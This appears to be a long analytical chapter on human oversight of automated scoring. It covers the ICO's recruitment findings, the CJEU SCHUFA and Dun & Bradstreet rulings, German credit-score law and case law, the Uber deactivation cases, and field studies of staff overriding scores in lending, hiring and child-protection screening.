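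The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has looked more closely at what recruiters do with the scores. Its report *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence that more than 30 employers gave voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. It was not an audit or an investigation, and it did not examine what happened to individual candidates. The ICO does not say how many employers had each problem. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most, so practice at other employers could be worse.

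The employers used automated tools mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career posts, where CVs contain little information. The ICO's *Key findings*, a chapter of the report, places most of this use early in the process, before candidates had direct contact with a person. Some tools scored CVs and written applications. Others scored games, psychometric tests or interview answers, and some predicted personality from the language and tone of a video interview.

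Many processes began with yes/no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant had the right to work in the UK, and automatically filtered out anyone who answered "no". The ICO does not count this as a decision, because the system applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. Lin drew a similar distinction in her spreadsheet example, but used it to decide whether a vendor could be liable. Neither approach protects an applicant who misreads the question.

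Most employers believed that their scoring tools only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand which candidates would go forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggests that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Some managers rubber-stamped those rejections, and in some cases nobody intervened.

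The ICO gives the example of a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions because the manager did not weigh those cases. A green candidate whose answers the manager read and considered received a human decision. Employers therefore cannot classify the whole process as "decision support" just because they review the top-rated candidates properly.

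At some employers, staff had helped design the scoring, for instance by choosing the traits that suited a role. The ICO did not accept this as human involvement in the decision, because it happened long before any candidate applied and could not change the outcome for a particular candidate. It did accept an arrangement in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, can consult other material such as CVs, and then decides.

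The ICO concluded that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, so they had not put the required safeguards in place or told candidates about these decisions in their privacy notices. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on. Some firms may automate rejections knowingly. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and human resources professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

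The regulator recognises that these tools can process large numbers of applications quickly and consistently. In its public research, people were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs, though warier of online behavioural tests. Employers reported faster hiring, candidates who were more engaged and did better in the final stages, and new staff who stayed longer. UK law allows solely automated decisions, so an employer can either give every candidate meaningful human review or accept that the system decides and apply the legal safeguards.

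### Why the rejected get less scrutiny

Employers have an understandable reason to review selectively. One company in the ICO's report receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places, so a large part of the time the software saves is time staff would otherwise have spent on people they were going to reject.

Employers are also more likely to discover one of the two kinds of mistake than the other. An interviewer will probably notice if the software puts forward someone unsuitable, but the employer never learns how a strong applicant it filtered out would have performed. The benefits that employers reported to the ICO, better final interviews and longer service, likewise concern only the people who passed the filter. An employer could see both benefits even if the filter was turning away many good applicants.

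Checking outcomes could reveal some errors, at least those that affect one group more than another. The ICO found that a few employers regularly reviewed their results for bias, but many had not fully assessed whether their process was fair.

Rejected applicants are poorly placed to report problems with these tools themselves. The privacy information that the ICO reviewed often described the tools only in general terms or referred candidates to another company's policy. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French version of a Reuters report, suggest that there have been few lawsuits partly because many applicants do not know that employers use such tools. Each Workday plaintiff must show that the AI scored their application, though they never saw how it was handled. Records of this may exist, since Workday acknowledged in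 court in 2025 that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up the label that Candidate Skills Match had given an applicant.

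## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score is itself the decision

Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions resembles one that the European Union's highest court rejected in 2023. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, has data on more than 68 million people, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas). It lends no money itself, but banks, landlords and phone companies use its scores to predict whether a person will pay. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023, case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score can itself be a decision about the person, even when another company grants or refuses the contract.

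### The refused loan and Article 22

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, which *To Score Is to Decide* (Genicot, Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives as 85.96%, and outlined how it calculates scores. It refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, calling these trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

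Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that protects the person's interests, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, which is what OQ wanted. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with its own rules, and the EU's AI Act adds a separate duty of human oversight.

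### How the Court applied the three conditions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble states that one "may include a measure". The Court held that the concept was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

On the second condition, the Court considered how SCHUFA produced the score, not what the bank did with it. The condition was met because SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan, and that companies had assumed a last human step of this kind kept them outside Article 22. On the Court's reasoning, that step was largely irrelevant because the score had already been produced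 automatically.

For the third condition, the Court of Justice looked at how banks use the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice concluded that a score with this much influence on the outcome affects the person significantly. It therefore ruled that an agency's automated scoring is a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Genicot points out that the Court seems to have swapped the first and third conditions, since whether the score determines if the consumer gets the loan concerns whether it is a decision.

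The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection, because it saw a risk that companies could get round Article 22 if one of them did the scoring and another took the formal decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its score to OQ. The bank might have to, but could not, because lenders generally do not know how an agency arrived at a score. Hubrig, in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), describes the result for rejected customers as a game of ping-pong, in which the bank referred them to SCHUFA and SCHUFA referred them back.

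Credit scoring is prohibited when lenders draw strongly on the scores, unless an exception applies. The only possible exception the Wiesbaden court saw was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act. It doubted that section 31 was sufficient, because the section regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court and did not find SCHUFA's scoring unlawful.

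In this type of proceeding, the national court establishes the facts and the EU court interprets the law, so the Court of Justice did not investigate how banks use scores. The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and "in almost all cases" was that court's finding. A court that found banks relied less on the same score could apply the ruling and conclude that the score was not a decision.

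### Measuring how strongly a lender relies on a score

Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, object that the judgment rests on a questionable premise, because in their experience credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to decide on the score alone. But a contract term is weak evidence of what loan officers do, and the ICO found a gap between rules and practice at UK employers. Still, the objection exposes a difficulty, because the Court did not say how to tell strong reliance from weak.

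The refusal rate among low scorers is, by itself, a poor measure of how much the score affects a bank's decisions. Suppose two banks each refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants who score below the cut-off. At the first bank, 900 of these applicants would have failed an income check anyway, so only 70 were refused because of their score. At the second, only 100 would have failed the income check, so the score accounts for 870 refusals. A better measure would compare applicants with similar incomes who score just above and just below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 600, and a bank approves 80% of those who score 605 but 3% of those who score 595, the score determines the outcome in most of these cases. Only the bank has the records needed for this comparison.

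It is also unclear whether this kind of difference matters legally. If the first bank refused all 970 people without opening their files, it relied entirely on the score, even for the 900 it would have refused on other grounds. Those 900 have as much reason as the other 70 to want to know whether the score was correct.

A refusal rate also does not show how carefully the bank's employee worked, just as an agreement rate cannot distinguish a good reviewer from a poor one. A bank's staff might study every low-scoring file and still refuse nearly all of them. On the Court's wording, the score could still count as a decision, because the Court asked how much the score affects people, regardless of how well anyone reviews it.

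German courts at first disagreed about what a rejected customer must prove. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that the score had been decisive if the third party receiving it paid for the agency's services, unless the agency could show otherwise. Payment is good evidence that a lender uses scores, but weaker evidence that it follows them. Two higher regional courts were stricter with claimants. OLG Nürnberg (2025) held that a score is not a decision if it is one criterion among several and the recipient has real freedom to depart from it. OLG München (2025) required claimants to show that a decision in their own case had rested at least mainly on the score, which few could do without seeing the bank's internal files.

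On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), made this much easier. Customers still have to show that a score decisively influenced a contract, but the court will presume that it did if they establish that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company took an unfavourable decision at around the same time, as Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* explains. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, presumably with evidence that the company refused for another reason. Customers can find the date of the decision in the refusal letter, and they can request a copy of their data from SCHUFA, which can show when it sent a score and to whom.

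### Answering for what clients do

Under the ruling, SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its clients use its scores. The same score could be a decision if one bank treats it as conclusive, but not if another considers it alongside other information. Genicot argues that this is hard to apply, because the GDPR requires an agency to inform people about automated decisions before it knows what a bank, landlord or employer will do with the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, for a reasonable fee, no matter how anyone later uses the scores.

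However, if agencies already put conditions on the use of scores into their contracts, as Boardman and Lölfing report, they could also require clients to report their cut-offs and how often they depart from them. SCHUFA has around 10,000 contractual partners, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score*. It could not watch individual loan officers, but it could collect figures from each partner. Moreover, most of the duties that follow from the ruling concern things the agency controls, such as explaining its method and correcting its data. The objection is stronger against the prohibition itself. Without an exception, an agency's scoring could become unlawful because its clients had stopped exercising judgement.

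A good score that does not lead to a loan is a more difficult case. The Wiesbaden court's finding covered only insufficient scores. An applicant with a high score may pass the cut-off and then be refused because of a low income. The score did not decide that outcome, so explaining it would not help the applicant. On this view, the same calculation is a decision for people below the cut-off but only information for people above it. Cut-offs also differ between banks, so the borrower with a score of 590 would fail at a bank that requires 600 but pass at one that requires 550. If OQ's 85.96% is the probability that she will pay, about one in seven people like her would not, even though the score sounds good.

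Good scores arguably count as decisions too. Article 22 is not limited to unfavourable decisions, and the Wiesbaden court had noted that the score normally determines "whether and how" a third party contracts with someone. A score that gets a borrower a loan at a higher interest rate can also affect them significantly. The most defensible position is probably that a good score counts when it largely determines the terms of the contract, but not when the bank refuses the loan for an unrelated reason. The Court did not have to decide this, because the lender had refused OQ's application after receiving negative information.

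### What an explanation must contain

SCHUFA had told OQ her score but kept the weightings secret. The Court of Justice ruled on this kind of secrecy on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. According to the summary in *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, the person must be able to understand which of their data were used in the assessment and how. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula is not enough, but the agency can show how different data would have changed the result. It cannot refuse to explain just by citing trade secrets. If an explanation would reveal protected information, a data protection authority or court must weigh the competing interests.

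If an agency tells the borrower with 590 points that he would have had 615 without a late payment last March, he can check whether he really paid late, and the loan officer can see that a single disputed entry accounts for the refusal. Without this information, a reviewer is unlikely to detect a mistake in the score. But the explanation would not show whether the agency gives late payments a sensible weight, or whether its scores disadvantage a particular group. Finding that out would require comparing many people's scores, as with the biased recommendations in the résumé experiment.

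The four cases before the BGH show how little SCHUFA used to explain. In 2023 it had sent the claimants tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities, and referred them to the internet for the rest. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered it to disclose the weighting of the most important criteria. The BGH overturned those rulings and sent the cases back because the Dresden court had not established whether the scores had decisively influenced any contract. If the Dresden court now finds that they did, the 2023 disclosures will not be enough.

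The BGH therefore gave rejected customers an easier route to an explanation, but gave nothing to people who want to check their score before they apply. dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score* reports that the claimants' lawyer argued at the hearing that people should get an explanation in time to correct errors before a bank refuses them. Hubrig criticises the BGH for reducing the right of access to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The criticism is fair as policy, but the outcome follows from the SCHUFA ruling, because if a score becomes a decision only when somebody relies on it, there is no decision to explain before then.

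### Germany's new law and SCHUFA's new score

Germany's parliament has tried to remove this difficulty by regulating scores directly. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, replaces section 31. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) bases the new section on the exception in Article 22 for decisions that a law authorises. The new section covers both the creation and use of scores, which addresses the Wiesbaden court's doubt about section 31.

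The permission comes with conditions. Nobody may score minors or base a score on age, sex, name, address, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or specially protected data such as health information. Any other data used must be demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. On request, whoever creates the score must disclose the personal data and criteria used, the weight of the most influential ones, how much the score can predict, and who received it. People also have the right to contest a decision based on a score, explain their side and have a human decide.

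Commentators disagree about whether this disclosure duty applies before a refusal. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the law does not make disclosure depend on negative consequences. Hubrig expects the new section to change little, because it follows the GDPR closely and so starts from the same threshold of decisive influence. The wording favours Reuters' reading, since the section imposes the duty on anyone who creates a score for its listed purposes and does not mention a refusal.

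EU law could still narrow the duty. Germany relied on an exception to Article 22, but that article doesn't cover a score that no lender draws on strongly. The Wiesbaden court had raised this problem with section 31, doubting that Germany had the power to add conditions for scores that were not decisions. Businesses criticised drafts of section 37a on related grounds. The credit agency CRIF, in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), called parts of the section contrary to EU law. Bitkom (2026), a digital industry association, said the section failed to provide legal certainty and objected to its complete ban on address data.

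SCHUFA has meanwhile simplified its score. The old calculation used 250 criteria, which the company kept secret. Since 17 March 2026 it has offered a score from 100 to 999 points based on 12 criteria, including payment problems and the age of a person's oldest credit card. People can look up their score for free, and SCHUFA plans to abolish the old scores by the end of 2028. The credit card criterion will tend to favour older customers, although the new law prohibits the use of age itself.

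People may understand how their score is calculated and still think it is wrong. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", though they saw no change in their finances. One had more than €300,000 in accessible funds. The complaints don't show how common such cases are, or whether the new score predicts payment less accurately than the old one. But a loan officer who sees such savings may have good reason to depart from the score.

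According to Hubrig, journalists revealed in July 2026 that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records, which it used to develop its models and did not mention to people who asked for their data. SCHUFA said it needed the records to develop its scoring scientifically. In October it announced it would disclose them on request.

### When a human step is only symbolic

The right to a human decision gives little protection if the person simply repeats the score. The Court of Justice did not have to assess the bank employee's work in OQ's case, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined a similar question eight months earlier, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In these cases, the company that ran the software also made the decisions, so the outcome depended on whether its staff had really been involved.

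Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud. It said its employees had made these decisions, not its software, and a lower court accepted this. On 4 April 2023 the appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Nobody had heard the drivers' side before dismissing them, and Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain automated systems that included a score for the probability of fraud.

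The appeal court's approach is closer than the SCHUFA test to the idea of human oversight used here, because the court asked about the reviewers' competence and the information available to them. A driver can explain an odd route or a cancelled trip that looks like fraud in the data, so a reviewer who never hears from the driver is less likely to notice a false alarm. The court also expected Uber to produce the evidence, which helps drivers because they can't see how the company reached its decision. The BGH's presumption helps rejected borrowers for a similar reason.

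A bank that buys scores could face both tests. If its staff examined each file competently, that would count in the bank's favour under the Amsterdam approach, but the agency's score could still be a decision if nearly everyone with a low score was refused. If staff instead approved many low scorers at random, they would weaken the link between score and outcome without providing real oversight.

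In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), from the French regulator, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine gives little guidance on how much human review is enough. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*).

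Hennis's tests for a real reviewer largely match the conditions for human oversight described earlier, such as authority, information and time. Hennis also wants reviewers to override the system often enough to prove that they can, but the number of overrides is poor evidence of real oversight.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The proposed text would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Supporters see this as a clarification. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that a company could then justify automation just by designing its service around it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise describes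 the proposal as a move away from the general ban on automated decisions.

The amendment would leave the SCHUFA ruling in place, so a score that lenders draw on strongly would still be a decision, but it would be easier to argue that the decision was lawful. Boardman and Lölfing think lenders and agencies could already try to rely on the exception for contractual necessity. The Court of Justice did not examine that exception in SCHUFA's case because the Wiesbaden court had ruled it out.

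National governments have so far resisted the change. The Council of the EU, which represents them, deleted it in its first draft, as *Datenschutz-Reform* reported in February 2026. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, and the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's data protection and online privacy provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking*. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a text.

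Changes to the right of access could matter as much as changes to Article 22. The Commission also wanted to make it easier for organisations to reject requests for personal data. The Council's first draft limited this to large numbers of similar requests made solely to cause harm. Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights, Turki (2026) recalls in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, which reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that criticises the Commission's proposal. A borrower who wants to use the BGH's presumption needs the same kind of access to find out whether SCHUFA sent the bank a score.

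## Staff who overrule scores in lending, hiring and child welfare

A loan officer who can see €300,000 in an applicant's account may be right to lend despite a poor score. It is harder to say whether staff who overrule scores usually improve decisions, because that depends on what they know and why they disagree. The best-known studies using records of real decisions date from 2018 to 2022 and concern older models than those now in use. Field studies from 2025 and 2026, most of them of lenders, broadly support the same conclusion, that staff tend to improve decisions when they know something relevant that the model does not.

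### Outcomes that nobody observes

To judge an override, you have to know what would have happened without it. If a loan officer lends to someone the model recommended refusing, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but if the officer refuses someone the model recommended approving, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the "label", the outcome used to check a prediction, exists only for people selected by an earlier decision.

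The problem also makes the known outcomes misleading. Suppose 100 applicants score 590, just below a bank's cut-off, and the officer lends to 20 of them because she has seen their signed contracts with reliable customers. Two of the 20 default. That 10% default rate is weak evidence about the other 80, who had no such contracts. If the bank lowered its cut-off to 590 because of this result, 30% of the new borrowers might default.

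Employers have the same difficulty with rejected applicants, and child-protection agencies have it with families they never visit. Researchers can partly avoid it by randomly choosing which staff may adjust a score, by comparing managers who face similar applicants, or by using outcomes that somebody else records, such as hospital visits.

### Suppliers who could adjust a credit model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that lent to their business customers by letting them pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose model estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time and recommended a credit limit. From 30 November 2018, about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, could also raise or lower that limit with a slider. An email told them to use the slider if they had their own information about a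 customer. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred the adjustments by comparing the amount each supplier lent with the recommended limit. The two differed by 62% on average, since many suppliers already had some freedom to depart from the model. This gap grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than in the control group. These suppliers made many small cuts and fewer large increases, which moved credit from the safest customers towards some whom the model rated lower, without increasing total lending.

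The adjustments did predict repayment. Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell 13% more for suppliers with the slider than for the control group. Their customers' average credit score, from a separate agency, rose two to three points more on a 100-point scale. Almost all of this improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than the control group on listed companies or on private companies that used social media.

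This pattern supports the main argument for letting staff overrule a model, which is that they may have relevant information the model lacks. A supplier may visit a customer's premises or hear about its future orders, and the model has the least information about customers that publish nothing. Suppliers were also more likely to have written a comment about a customer when they departed further from the model's limit.

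Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results than the control group. They may have accepted later payment to win sales. Their orders rose by 68% more than the control group's, but that figure relies partly on customers' own projections and is surprisingly large given that total lending did not rise. An override that looks wrong by the model's target may still suit the organisation's wider aims.

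Two months is a short time to judge lending, and the researchers did not preregister their comparisons between types of customer. One researcher also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Both groups could depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports that credit risk fell more and orders rose more for suppliers with the slider.

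### Managers who overruled a job test

Overrides had the opposite effect in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone they liked. The firms wanted workers to stay longer because new staff spent much of their short time in the job on paid training. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 15% longer.

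The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow one. They could not check each exception, since nobody knows how long the rejected applicant would have stayed, so they compared managers. Suppose two managers each have 20 green and 20 yellow applicants for ten jobs. The first hires ten greens, and the second hires six greens and four yellows. If the second manager chose the four yellows because she had noticed something the test missed, her ten recruits should stay at least as long as the first manager's.

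Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test results. The researchers concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. They found it unlikely that managers were accepting shorter service to get workers who were better in other respects. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, concludes that relying on the scores identifies long-serving workers better than relying on managers' own judgement.

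The result is an average, so some of the exceptions may have been good decisions. It also comes from jobs where the manager had probably met the applicant only briefly, whereas the suppliers did business with the companies they were judging. A firm should be more sceptical of an override based on an interview impression than of one based on a fact a colleague could check.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

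State law requires Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, to investigate some reports of possible child abuse or neglect, mainly those alleging abuse. For the rest, a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have consulted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool after reading the allegation and the family's records. The tool gives the report a score from 1 to 20, using county records on matters such as earlier child welfare reports, criminal justice and behavioural health.

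Supervisors review the screeners' recommendations whatever the score, but investigation becomes the default for the highest scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a version of the tool that labelled a report a "mandatory screen-in" when the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more. Staff could still close the report without an investigation if a supervisor approved.

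For part of the period up to December 2017, a technical fault gave the model wrong inputs, often by recording zero where a family had a history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the score staff saw, the score they should have seen, and what staff did.

Staff took the tool into account. Among reports that deserved the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. Among the families they visited, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the others. Reports that deserved the "mandatory" label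 had about the same chance of an investigation even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They overrode the "mandatory" label, meaning they did not investigate, for 43% of the reports that carried it by mistake and 34% of all reports that carried it. This suggests only a modest ability to tell mistaken labels from correct ones. But some overrides of correct labels were probably justified, because a family with a troubling history can be the subject of a trivial complaint.

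These screeners had good conditions for catching errors. They heard the allegation, which the model did not use, and could open the county records that supplied its inputs. If the model had missed an earlier removal because of the fault, the screener could still see it. They had also done the job before the tool existed, and new staff who have only worked with a score might do worse. A faulty input is also easier to notice than a model that gives accurate inputs the wrong weight. The study measures errors against the score the model should have produced, not against what happened to the children.

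### Children whom nobody investigated

A later trial in Colorado did measure what happened to the children. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned whether teams of social workers could see a similar score for each family. It covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records, which include children whom nobody investigated. This largely removes the selective-labels problem, although a hospital visit is only an indirect sign of abuse or neglect.

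When the teams could see a family's score, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries. That difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07), but the difference in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit is (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring families more often when they could. With scores visible, they chose different families within each range of scores, and the children they did not investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children in the control group.

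The teams' notes suggest that the score changed what they discussed, although an auditor who looked only at how often they agreed with it would have concluded that they were ignoring it. With the score available, they more often mentioned who had custody, the other children in the home, and what was new compared with the family's past. The score summarised the family's history but left out the current allegation, so the teams could concentrate on information that only they had.

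The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule did not clearly outperform the teams who could see the score. The county never tried it, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how much an investigation helps a child.

### Racial disparities with and without workers' judgement

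People can correct a model's mistakes about individuals and still treat one group worse than another. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions of Allegheny County staff who used the tool with the decisions its scores alone would have produced. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected figures in an *Extended Analysis*. The table shows the share of children whose reports led, or would have led, to an investigation.

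| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers' judgement therefore kept the racial gap far below what the score alone would have produced. GroupLens (2022), a research lab that summarised the work, describes a worker who dismissed a parent's prison record from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the current allegation. Decisions like this can narrow the gap even if the worker is not thinking about race.

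The comparison exaggerates how much of the difference comes from judgement, because 58% of all children would have been investigated under the score-only rule, while staff investigated fewer than half. A stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap. The county also never intended decisions to rest on the score alone. In the original paper, the score alone was more accurate than the staff (51.0% against 46.5%), but in the corrected analysis, which used new data, it was slightly less accurate (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now say neither can be called better. Their measure of accuracy is also based on the outcomes the tool predicts, and staff have to consider other things too.

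Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied whether introducing the tool made staff decisions more or less equal. They compared reports made between 2010 and the tool's introduction in August 2016 with reports made from then until 2020. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

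Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes in the county. Still, their result fits with Cheng and colleagues' finding. The score alone would probably have widened the racial gap, but it narrowed the gap when staff used it alongside their own judgement. A county that looked only at racial disparities in the scores might have rejected a tool that made its decisions more equal.

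### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

The fullest recent evidence on why some overrides fail comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed about 18,500 loans the company approved in 2024. The company had let AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought loan officers back partly because the AI rejected too many applicants, since a legal cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more. An officer now reads the AI's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and decides.

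The officers often overruled the AI. It had recommended refusal for 61% of the loans they approved, and they generally lent more, for longer and at lower interest than it suggested. The researchers estimated that in 52% of cases the officers' terms were more profitable than the AI's would have been. But on average their terms earned the company slightly less, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a minority of large losses outweighed many small gains.

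The study is more informative about the circumstances in which officers did better or worse than about whether they were right to lend. For loans that the AI recommended refusing, the researchers estimated the profit as if the company had lent on the AI's suggested terms, although following its advice would have meant no loan. The data also exclude applicants whom the officers refused.

Private information improved officers' results relative to the AI's. For each loan, the researchers subtracted the AI's estimated profit from the officer's, as a percentage of the amount lent. Compared with other loans, this difference was about 0.9 points higher where the officer's notes recorded support from the borrower's family, and about 0.6 points higher where they explained a lawsuit, for example by saying that the borrower was the one suing. Personal ties had the opposite effect, with the difference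 about 1.1 points lower when officer and borrower came from the same home town. Favouritism seems to have outweighed any advantage from knowing more about someone from home.

Officers also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, a count the company displayed on a large screen in their meeting room. They did worse in the last working hour on Fridays and just before dinner too, although these two effects weakened when the researchers considered all the factors together. Such differences are noise, meaning variation in decisions that is unrelated to the case.

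Noise is especially harmful when the model is usually right. Suppose an officer overrides 10% of recommendations at random and the model is wrong in 5% of cases. By the error formula given earlier, the error rate rises from 5% to 14%, because nearly all the overrides reverse correct recommendations. A model doesn't add this noise because it treats identical cases identically, though it may repeat its own mistakes. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on complex and risky ones, where the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for organisations that send their hardest cases to a person, who doesn't have better information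 just because a case is difficult.

A score can also make staff more consistent with one another. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial disparities varied less from worker to worker after the county adopted the tool.

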